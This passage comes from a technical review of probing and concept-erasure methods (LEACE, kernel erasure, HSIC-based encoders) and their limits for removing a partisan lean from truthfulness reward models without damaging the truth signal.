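Linear reversal was the most reliable method in the last three layers, and nonlinear reversal was the most reliable in the earlier ones. More reliable edits tended to change BERT's verb predictions more.

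Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion scores badly because it produces hidden states that correspond to no possible sentence. An English subject is singular or plural, so a validation probe is never trained on an example that is neither. Partisanship is different because neutral statements exist, and a developer could include them when training the validation probe.

The scoring method may also contribute to deletion's low scores. If a validation probe assigns 90% probability to one value after an edit, completeness is 0.9 for a reversal that targeted that value, but only 0.2 for a deletion, which aims for an even split. AlterRep's best setting was α = 0.1, which moves a state only slightly further than deletion with the same probes would. A confident probe's prediction flips after a small step across the boundary, but it is evenly split only when the state is almost exactly on the boundary.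 So the low scores don't prove that deletion is useless for removing a partisan gap.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B Instruct and a very small Pythia model. Its own reversal method, HDMI, was generally more reliable than AlterRep, but these tests were again about grammar.

### When the probe draws on something else

Causal probing assumes that the probe has found the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions, where the hidden state splits cleanly into concept features and main-task features, and the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. A probe trained to maximize the margin between the two classes will still use the task features if they also help separate the examples closest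 to the boundary, because a small weight on them widens the margin. Projecting out this probe's direction then damages the task features.

To test this, they trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, and assumed that these "clean" classifiers didn't use the concept, so removing it should have had no effect. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced this classifier to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers depended on the concept.

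Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier that hadn't relied on the unwanted concept began to rely on it partway through, before its accuracy collapsed.

The same false alarm could easily arise with truth and ideology. In the earlier example, where 60% of left-leaning statements and 40% of right-leaning ones were true, erasure changed the scores of a head that ignored ideology, because the erased direction also carried some information about truth. A researcher who looked only at the change would wrongly conclude that the head had used ideology. Comparing the result with the erasure of random directions wouldn't expose the mistake, because random directions carry hardly any information about truth. Elazar and colleagues' other control might expose it, because restoring the political labels wouldn't restore the lost information about truth. The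 simplest precaution is to fit the direction on data with the same share of true statements on both sides.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method on a clean classifier first. But their way of making one is risky for truthfulness reward models, because most of Fulay and colleagues' models had a partisan gap even though political side hardly varied in the training data. A safer reference would be a head trained on true and false statements from both sides in equal numbers, with a check that equally true statements get equal average scores.

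### Tam's partisan direction

Tam's study of the text-generating model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the most detailed causal test of partisanship so far. The partisan probes mentioned earlier come from the same study, which used 190,491 congressional tweets from September 2016 to February 2023. When asked directly, the model correctly named the author's party for 64.4% of the tweets.

Probes on the hidden states did much better. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.70 in the first five layers and passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18 it was 0.945 (0.935 on tweets held out from training), compared with 0.715 for the difference between the party means. Tam chose layer 18 for the edits because partisanship was easy to read there and enough later layers remained for an edit to affect the text.

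Tam then had the model complete 150 prompts on contested subjects, either removing the component along the probe's weights or pushing the hidden state left or right by 15 to 30% of its length. When pushed left, the model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with benefits for low-paid workers, citing the Economic Policy Institute. When pushed right, it cited the libertarian Cato Institute on costs to families. The effect extended to some prompts that weren't explicitly political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

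Steering also produced invented quotations. Steering the model right on the prompt "Medicare for All would" made it attribute a warning about a tax increase of "20–30%" to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Steering it left on a prompt about enlarging the Supreme Court made it say that Barack Obama had called the idea a "grave threat". Tam could not trace these statements to any source. The speakers are real and usually fit the side the model was steered toward, so the partisan direction apparently connects to what the model has learned about who speaks for which side.

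Removal gave uneven results. The model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but gave a conservative completion about Medicare for All, and its completions about repealing Obamacare and enlarging the Supreme Court kept a left-leaning framing. Tam suggests that partisanship occupies several directions, and also proposes that the lean may be spread through the model's weights or that later layers may rebuild it from other information.

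The steering results are good evidence that something along this direction affects the text, but weaker evidence that the direction is partisanship alone or that the model normally relies on it. Tam gives examples of the effects but doesn't count how often they occurred or compare them with the effects of random directions. The published examples also omit the unedited model's completions, so a reader can't tell how much removing the direction changed or whether the model would have invented quotations anyway. Some examples don't fit the expected pattern. For instance, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare when steered to the right.

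### Why removing a probe's weights can leave a lean

As noted earlier, Tam's edit left the party means apart, and this could also explain the uneven results. Let d be the difference between the two parties' mean hidden states and v the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. Removing the component along v changes the difference between the means to

d′ = d − (v·d) v.

This is zero only if d and v point along the same line. A good probe usually points in a different direction from d, because it gives less weight to noisy directions. For Gaussian data with covariance Σ_W within each party, the best linear probe is proportional to Σ_W⁻¹d.

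Suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 5 and 1 within each party, and the party means differ by d = (3, 2). The best probe has weights proportional to (0.12, 2), so it relies almost entirely on the quieter coordinate. It ranks a random pair of tweets correctly 93% of the time, against 73% for the mean difference, which is close to Tam's figures. Removing the probe's direction leaves

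d′ = (2.87, −0.17),

about 80% as long as the original difference. A new probe could still rank 66% of pairs correctly.

What happens to the output depends on what the later computation uses. The table shows three possible linear heads.

| Head's weights | Gap before removal | Gap after removal |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | −0.17 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2.87 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 3.04 |

The edit nearly closes the first gap, hardly affects the second and triples the third, where the two coordinates had partly cancelled each other out. To equalise the means, a developer has to remove d, as LEACE does. Later layers in Tam's model are nonlinear and could respond in more complicated ways, but a mixture of neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning results is unsurprising after an edit that doesn't equalise the means.

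Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two directions are in practice. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three text-generating models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d.

A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Each direction was tested for how well it detected the property and how strongly adding it to the hidden state changed the model's behaviour. For a fair comparison, the added directions were scaled so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

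The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the directions that steered best were always closer to the mean difference than to the best probe. A direction close to the best probe changed truthfulness on TruthfulQA only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

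At the probe end, the cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. By the formula above, removing such a direction would leave 89 to 97% of the distance between the group means. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test removal or political content, so this calculation only indicates how large the problem could be for partisanship.

### The same test on a reward model

A reward model returns one number, so a researcher can measure the effect of an edit without judging whether a paragraph sounds conservative. The closest existing example is *One Bias After Another*, in which researchers fitted a length direction on mathematics answers, removed it, and measured the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so that model had used length. In the Skywork model built on Llama, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The length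 direction had apparently been lowering the scores of long answers, even though longer answers scored higher overall. Likewise, a model's scores could lean one way politically while the reward head's use of ideology pushes them the other way.

The choice of fitting texts matters even more at a linear head. Applying LEACE changes each text's reward by −(w·d) times the text's partisan score, where w·d is the partisan gap on the fitting texts. If a researcher fits d on TwinViews, the test will therefore show an effect whenever TwinViews shows a gap, so it adds nothing to the original measurement. The test becomes informative when the researcher fits d on other texts, in which left- and right-leaning versions match in truth, negation and tone, then removes d and measures how much of the TwinViews gap remains.

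The truth gap, measured relative to the spread of the rewards, needs checking at the same time. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) edits 100 correct answers to make them wrong and 100 wrong answers to make them correct, then reports the average change in reward and how often the reward moves in the expected direction. Running this test before and after removing d would show whether the reward model still responds to truth.

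| Partisan gap after the edit | Truth gap after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly gone | About the same | The reward used ideology, and the edit separated it from truth |
| Mostly gone | Smaller | The removed direction also carried truth, or the fitting texts still linked the two |
| About the same | About the same | The lean comes from something else, such as negation |
| About the same | Smaller | The edit damaged truth and missed the source of the lean |

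Editing earlier layers could show where the lean enters the reward. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did this for features such as length and bold type. They found the individual neurons, mostly in early layers, whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature, and fixed each neuron's activity at its median. Any remaining difference in reward between two answers can't come from differences in those neurons. In one example, the FsfairX reward model scored a well-formatted but false explanation of why leaves change colour above a true one, and the edit reversed that ranking.

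The average effect was much smaller than this example suggests. When the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. Either the chosen neurons carried little of the preference for length, or other neurons could supply the same information. A political version of the test would have the same ambiguity. Kumar and colleagues' objection would also apply, because neurons that correlate with political side may also respond to truth.

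## Whether linear removal is enough and what stronger removal costs

LEACE closes the average partisan gap by giving left- and right-leaning statements the same mean hidden state. The two groups can still differ in other ways that a nonlinear probe can detect. Whether those differences are also worth removing depends on what takes the hidden states as input after the erasure and on how much of the truth signal a stronger method would destroy.

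### Equal means with the politics still readable

Suppose a reward model represents a policy statement's topic and stance as two coordinates. Coordinate a is +1 if the statement concerns the economy and −1 if it concerns personal conduct, such as drug use. Coordinate b is +1 if it favours more government control and −1 if it favours less. In a simplified version of politics, the left wants more control of the economy and less of personal conduct, and the right wants the reverse.

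| Statement | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, economy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Left, personal conduct | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right, economy | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right, personal conduct | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With equal numbers of each kind of statement, both sides have the mean (0, 0). LEACE therefore has no difference in means to remove, and no linear probe can beat guessing, yet the product a × b always identifies the side. This is an XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which side depends on whether the two coordinates match and neither coordinate alone predicts it.

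Erasure can also leave such a pattern behind. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example with two points in each group. A straight line separates the groups before LEACE is applied, and a curve can still separate them afterward.

### What could use the remaining traces

A fixed linear head on the erased final layer can't turn an XOR pattern into an average partisan gap, because its average reward for a group depends only on the group's mean. It can still produce gaps on individual topics. For example, a head with a weight of 1 on b scores the left two points higher on the economy and the right two points higher on personal conduct. Stronger erasure wouldn't necessarily remove these gaps. An eraser that deleted a and kept b would stop any probe from detecting the political side, but both gaps would remain.

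The spread of the rewards can also differ between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Suppose there are equally many of each, and both have bell-shaped rewards with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for left-leaning statements and 1 for right-leaning ones. About 80% of the statements with a reward above 2 would then lean left. This matters when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of many answers or to train a language model, because both procedures select for high scores. Training also changes the texts that the reward model scores, and LEACE equalises the means only on the texts used to fit it.

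Erasure at an earlier layer is less secure because the later layers are nonlinear. Two neurons can recover a statement's political side if one outputs a + b when this is positive and the other outputs −(a + b) when that is positive. Their outputs add up to 2 for every left-leaning statement in the table and 0 for every right-leaning one, so a later linear head could use the sum. Retraining creates a similar risk. The layers after an early eraser can learn to compute such sums, and if the eraser is at the last layer, training can change the hidden states that enter it until the two means differ again.

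For a reward model with a linear head, the simplest precaution is therefore to erase at the last layer, after any other training, and to refit the eraser on text that the language model writes as it trains. Nonlinear erasure is more attractive if the developer has to edit an earlier layer or plans to use a nonlinear head.

### Adversaries and kernels

The oldest nonlinear approach is adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the unwanted attribute from the main model's hidden states, while the main model is trained to do its task and make those predictions fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this on several tasks and demographic attributes in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same hidden states did substantially better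 than chance. Training had defeated that particular adversary without removing the information from the hidden states.

Kernel methods look for nonlinear patterns more systematically. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two vectors that equals the dot product of their expanded versions. For the coordinates a and b, a polynomial kernel of degree two adds features such as a² and a × b, so the XOR pattern becomes linear in the expanded space. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied R-LACE in that space, training a projection against a classifier. They then trained a neural network to make the corresponding change to the original vectors.

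They used this to erase gender from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers could sort the vectors into male- and female-biased words with over 99% accuracy. After erasure, a classifier with the same polynomial kernel as the eraser averaged 59%, not far above chance. But a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels gave no better protection.

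Each kernel covers only some patterns. For instance, if political side depended on the product of three coordinates, no feature in the degree-two kernel would correlate with it. Even within the expanded space, the projection stops only linear classifiers from recovering political side.

One of their results favours linear removal. They measured how closely the vectors associated male and female first names with scientific and artistic fields. This bias fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one. The test measures similarity between vectors, which is closer to what a linear reward head does than to what a neural probe does. Nonlinear erasure can therefore hide much more from a stronger classifier without further reducing the bias that a simple readout shows.

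### Matching whole distributions

More recent methods try to make the groups' entire distributions of hidden states alike. Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses a perpendicular projection, but searches for the one that best matches the groups' densities, meaning how the hidden states in each group are spread out. The developer fixes how many dimensions to keep. Because a projection can only delete directions, it can remove more information than necessary. In the XOR example, it would have to delete either a or b entirely.

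Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead minimise a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. For n texts, they estimate it as

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²,

where K contains the similarity between every pair of hidden states, L contains the similarity between every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when texts with similar hidden states tend to have the same label. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the hidden states and the labels are fully independent. Obliviator repeats two steps:

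1. Train a small network, the encoder, to transform the hidden states so that their HSIC with the unwanted attribute falls while their HSIC with the original states stays high. If the developer has labels for the main task, the encoder also keeps its HSIC with those high.
2. Among smooth functions of the encoder's output that don't correlate with the attribute, choose those that best preserve the rest of the information. These become the input to the next round.

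Removing the attribute in a single round worked worse and produced a misleading test result. After one round with a larger encoder, neural probes could only guess the attribute, but another classifier, a support vector machine, still predicted it with about 80% accuracy. After Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, new neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The first probes had failed because they were hard to train, so a developer should try several kinds of probe before concluding that an attribute is gone.

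In *MUtE* (2026), published in September, researchers still described general nonlinear erasure as "an open challenge". A simpler method with a conditional guarantee comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their encoder e turns a hidden state h into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d reconstructs h from the code and the attribute's label c. Training minimises

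‖h − d(e(h), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(h), c).

The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder doesn't need to include it in the code. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code retains as much information about h as any label-independent code could.

The proof assumes that everything else in the hidden state is independent of the attribute. Truth and political side violate this assumption whenever one side's claims are true more often. Simai and colleagues tested this kind of violation on simulated data with three hidden factors, making one factor increasingly dependent on the attribute. The code hid the attribute at every level of dependence, and the two unrelated factors remained almost perfectly recoverable. The dependent factor became gradually harder to recover, and in a truthfulness reward model that factor would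 be truth.

The developer also has to train a new reward head, because the old one doesn't fit the new code. Alternatively, the decoder could reconstruct every statement with the same political label and pass the result to the old head, which would score all statements as if they came from one side. Nobody appears to have tried this on a reward model, and reconstruction errors could affect the scores. When Simai and colleagues repeatedly replaced hidden states in a text-generating Qwen model with reconstructions, the output became unusable even when they left the label unchanged.

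### Erasure and accuracy on biographies and tweets

Researchers have measured the side effects of these methods only for attributes such as gender and dialect, not partisanship, and only on hidden states from text encoders and text-generating models. The usual tests are Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies from which a probe predicts the person's profession, and DIAL, a set of tweets in African-American or Standard American English. For DIAL, researchers erase the dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race, and a probe predicts either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user.

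The table gives results for Simai and colleagues' method on BERT, with accuracies in per cent. They tested each erased code with a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the table shows the best result of the three in each case.

| Task | Erased attribute | Guessing the attribute | Attribute accuracy after erasure | Task accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
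| Profession, 28 classes | Gender | 53.7 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Mention of another user | Dialect | 50.1 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
| Sentiment | Dialect | 63.1 | 64.1 | 67.2 |

Before erasure, a probe could identify gender in the biographies over 99% of the time and profession about 80% of the time. In Simai and colleagues' comparison, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was down to 56%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at only 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. The newer method therefore loses much less profession accuracy, though six points is still a large loss. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since many professions in the data are mostly male or mostly female.

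Even this erasure isn't complete. Simai and colleagues tested whether the code and the dialect were statistically independent, using 20 separate samples of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, they never detected any dependence. With 5,000, they detected it in 13 of the 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for sentiment.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduces accuracy less in more capable models. When Obliviator was given profession labels and applied to hidden states from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it removed gender information with only a mild loss of accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model organises its information, not just the real-world link between gender and profession. This is encouraging for large reward models, because the results on political lean come from comparatively small ones.

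Their experiment on skewed data is the most relevant to truth and politics. They varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated, then erased dialect from the hidden states of DeepMoji, an older text encoder. They did this without using the sentiment labels, until probes could identify dialect only 55% of the time.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Share of sad tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
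|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 20% | 72.4 | 57.8 |

When the two were unrelated, erasing dialect caused a loss of less than one point. With a 60/40 split, like the one used earlier for true claims on the left and right, the loss was six points. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which make it harder to estimate the true dependence. But if the correlation is real, some loss is unavoidable even with a perfect estimate.

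### How much can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives an upper limit on what any method can keep. Let h be the original hidden state, z the erased one and s the political side. The mutual information I(z; h) measures in bits how much z reveals about h. For any three variables,

I(z; h) = I(z; s) + I(z; h | s) − I(z; s | h).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because the eraser computes z from h alone and z can't reveal anything about the side that h doesn't. So

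I(z; h) = I(z; h | s) ≤ H(h | s),

where H(h | s) is the uncertainty about the hidden state that remains once the side is known.

The paper assumes a finite number of possible hidden states, each of which occurs on only one side. An eraser can then reach the limit if the two sides have the same list of probabilities, in any order. It pairs each left-leaning state with an equally probable right-leaning one and gives both the same output. If the probabilities don't match, the eraser has to assign some outputs at random and loses more information. Every bit of information kept above the limit leaks at least one bit about the side.

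For example, suppose the hidden state records only whether a claim is true and which side it favours. Half of the claims lean each way, and 60% of the left-leaning and 40% of the right-leaning ones are true. The hidden state then contains 1.97 bits, one for the side and 0.97 for truth once the side is known. Under this limit, perfect erasure of the side can keep at most 0.97 of those bits, but that doesn't guarantee that nearly all the truth signal can survive.

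But the only pairing that reaches the limit keeps no information about truth. True claims make up 60% of the left-leaning claims and false claims make up 60% of the right-leaning ones, so the eraser gives these two groups the same output. It gives the other output to false left-leaning and true right-leaning claims. Half of the claims with each output are true, so the 0.97 bits that the erased state keeps don't help distinguish true claims from false ones. The limit applies to total information, but a developer of a truthfulness reward model needs information about truth.

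An eraser designed to protect truth would do better, but it can't be perfect either. If z is independent of side, then any rule that uses z to accept claims as true must accept the same share of claims from both sides. The shares that really are true differ by 20 percentage points, so the error rates on the two sides must add up to at least 20 points. With equally many claims from each side, accuracy can't exceed 90%. In general,

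highest accuracy = 1 − |p1 − p0| / 2,

where p1 and p0 are again the shares of left- and right-leaning claims that are true. For the most skewed tweets in Akbari and colleagues' experiment, this ceiling would be 70% if the test tweets had the same skew and the groups were equal in size. The measured accuracy was 58%, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole loss.

Linear erasure does not impose this ceiling. The reward with equal averages in the earlier table gave true claims 0.8 or 1 and false claims −0.2 or 0, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them perfectly. This is possible because the four scores still reveal which side a claim belongs to. Linear erasure lowers the scores of one side's claims relative to the other's, while complete erasure makes some true claims indistinguishable from false ones. A truth-conditional version of complete erasure would avoid these errors, since a score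 equal to the truth label satisfies it.

### Errors that an average would hide

The errors in this example, which total 10%, aren't spread evenly across the groups. An eraser can correctly mark all the true right-leaning claims and two thirds of the true left-leaning ones, along with all the false left-leaning claims and two thirds of the false right-leaning ones. The remaining true left-leaning and false right-leaning claims are indistinguishable in the erased state, so the reward model has to treat them alike.

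| Claims | Share of the set | Accuracy if the mixed group counts as false | Accuracy if the mixed group counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, left-leaning | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| False, left-leaning | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| True, right-leaning | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| False, right-leaning | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Both choices are equally accurate overall, but one rejects a third of true left-leaning claims and the other accepts a third of false right-leaning ones. If right-leaning claims were true more often than left-leaning ones, one choice would reject true right-leaning claims and the other would accept false left-leaning ones.

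A general benchmark would barely reveal either problem. Fulay and colleagues found some political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA. If 2% of a benchmark were claims like these, the errors would lower the overall score by only 0.2 percentage points. A reward model that got a third of one side's true claims wrong would still have been within the five-point tolerance in *One Bias After Another*.

Accuracy therefore needs separate measurement for claims that favour each side, with true and false claims kept apart. Because reward models work by comparison, a developer should also check how often a true claim outscores a false one in four kinds of pair:

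- both claims lean left;
- both lean right;
- the true claim leans left and the false one right;
- the true claim leans right and the false one left.

A bias against one side changes only the last two figures, in opposite directions, so averaging them can hide it, whereas a weaker truth signal lowers all four. Comparing the figures before and after an edit, on claims not used to fit it, would show which kind of damage the edit has done.

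These measurements need more political claims than existing truthfulness datasets seem to contain. With 100 claims in each group and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error for each group is three points, so a five-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. A difference that size would be clear with 1,000 claims in each group.
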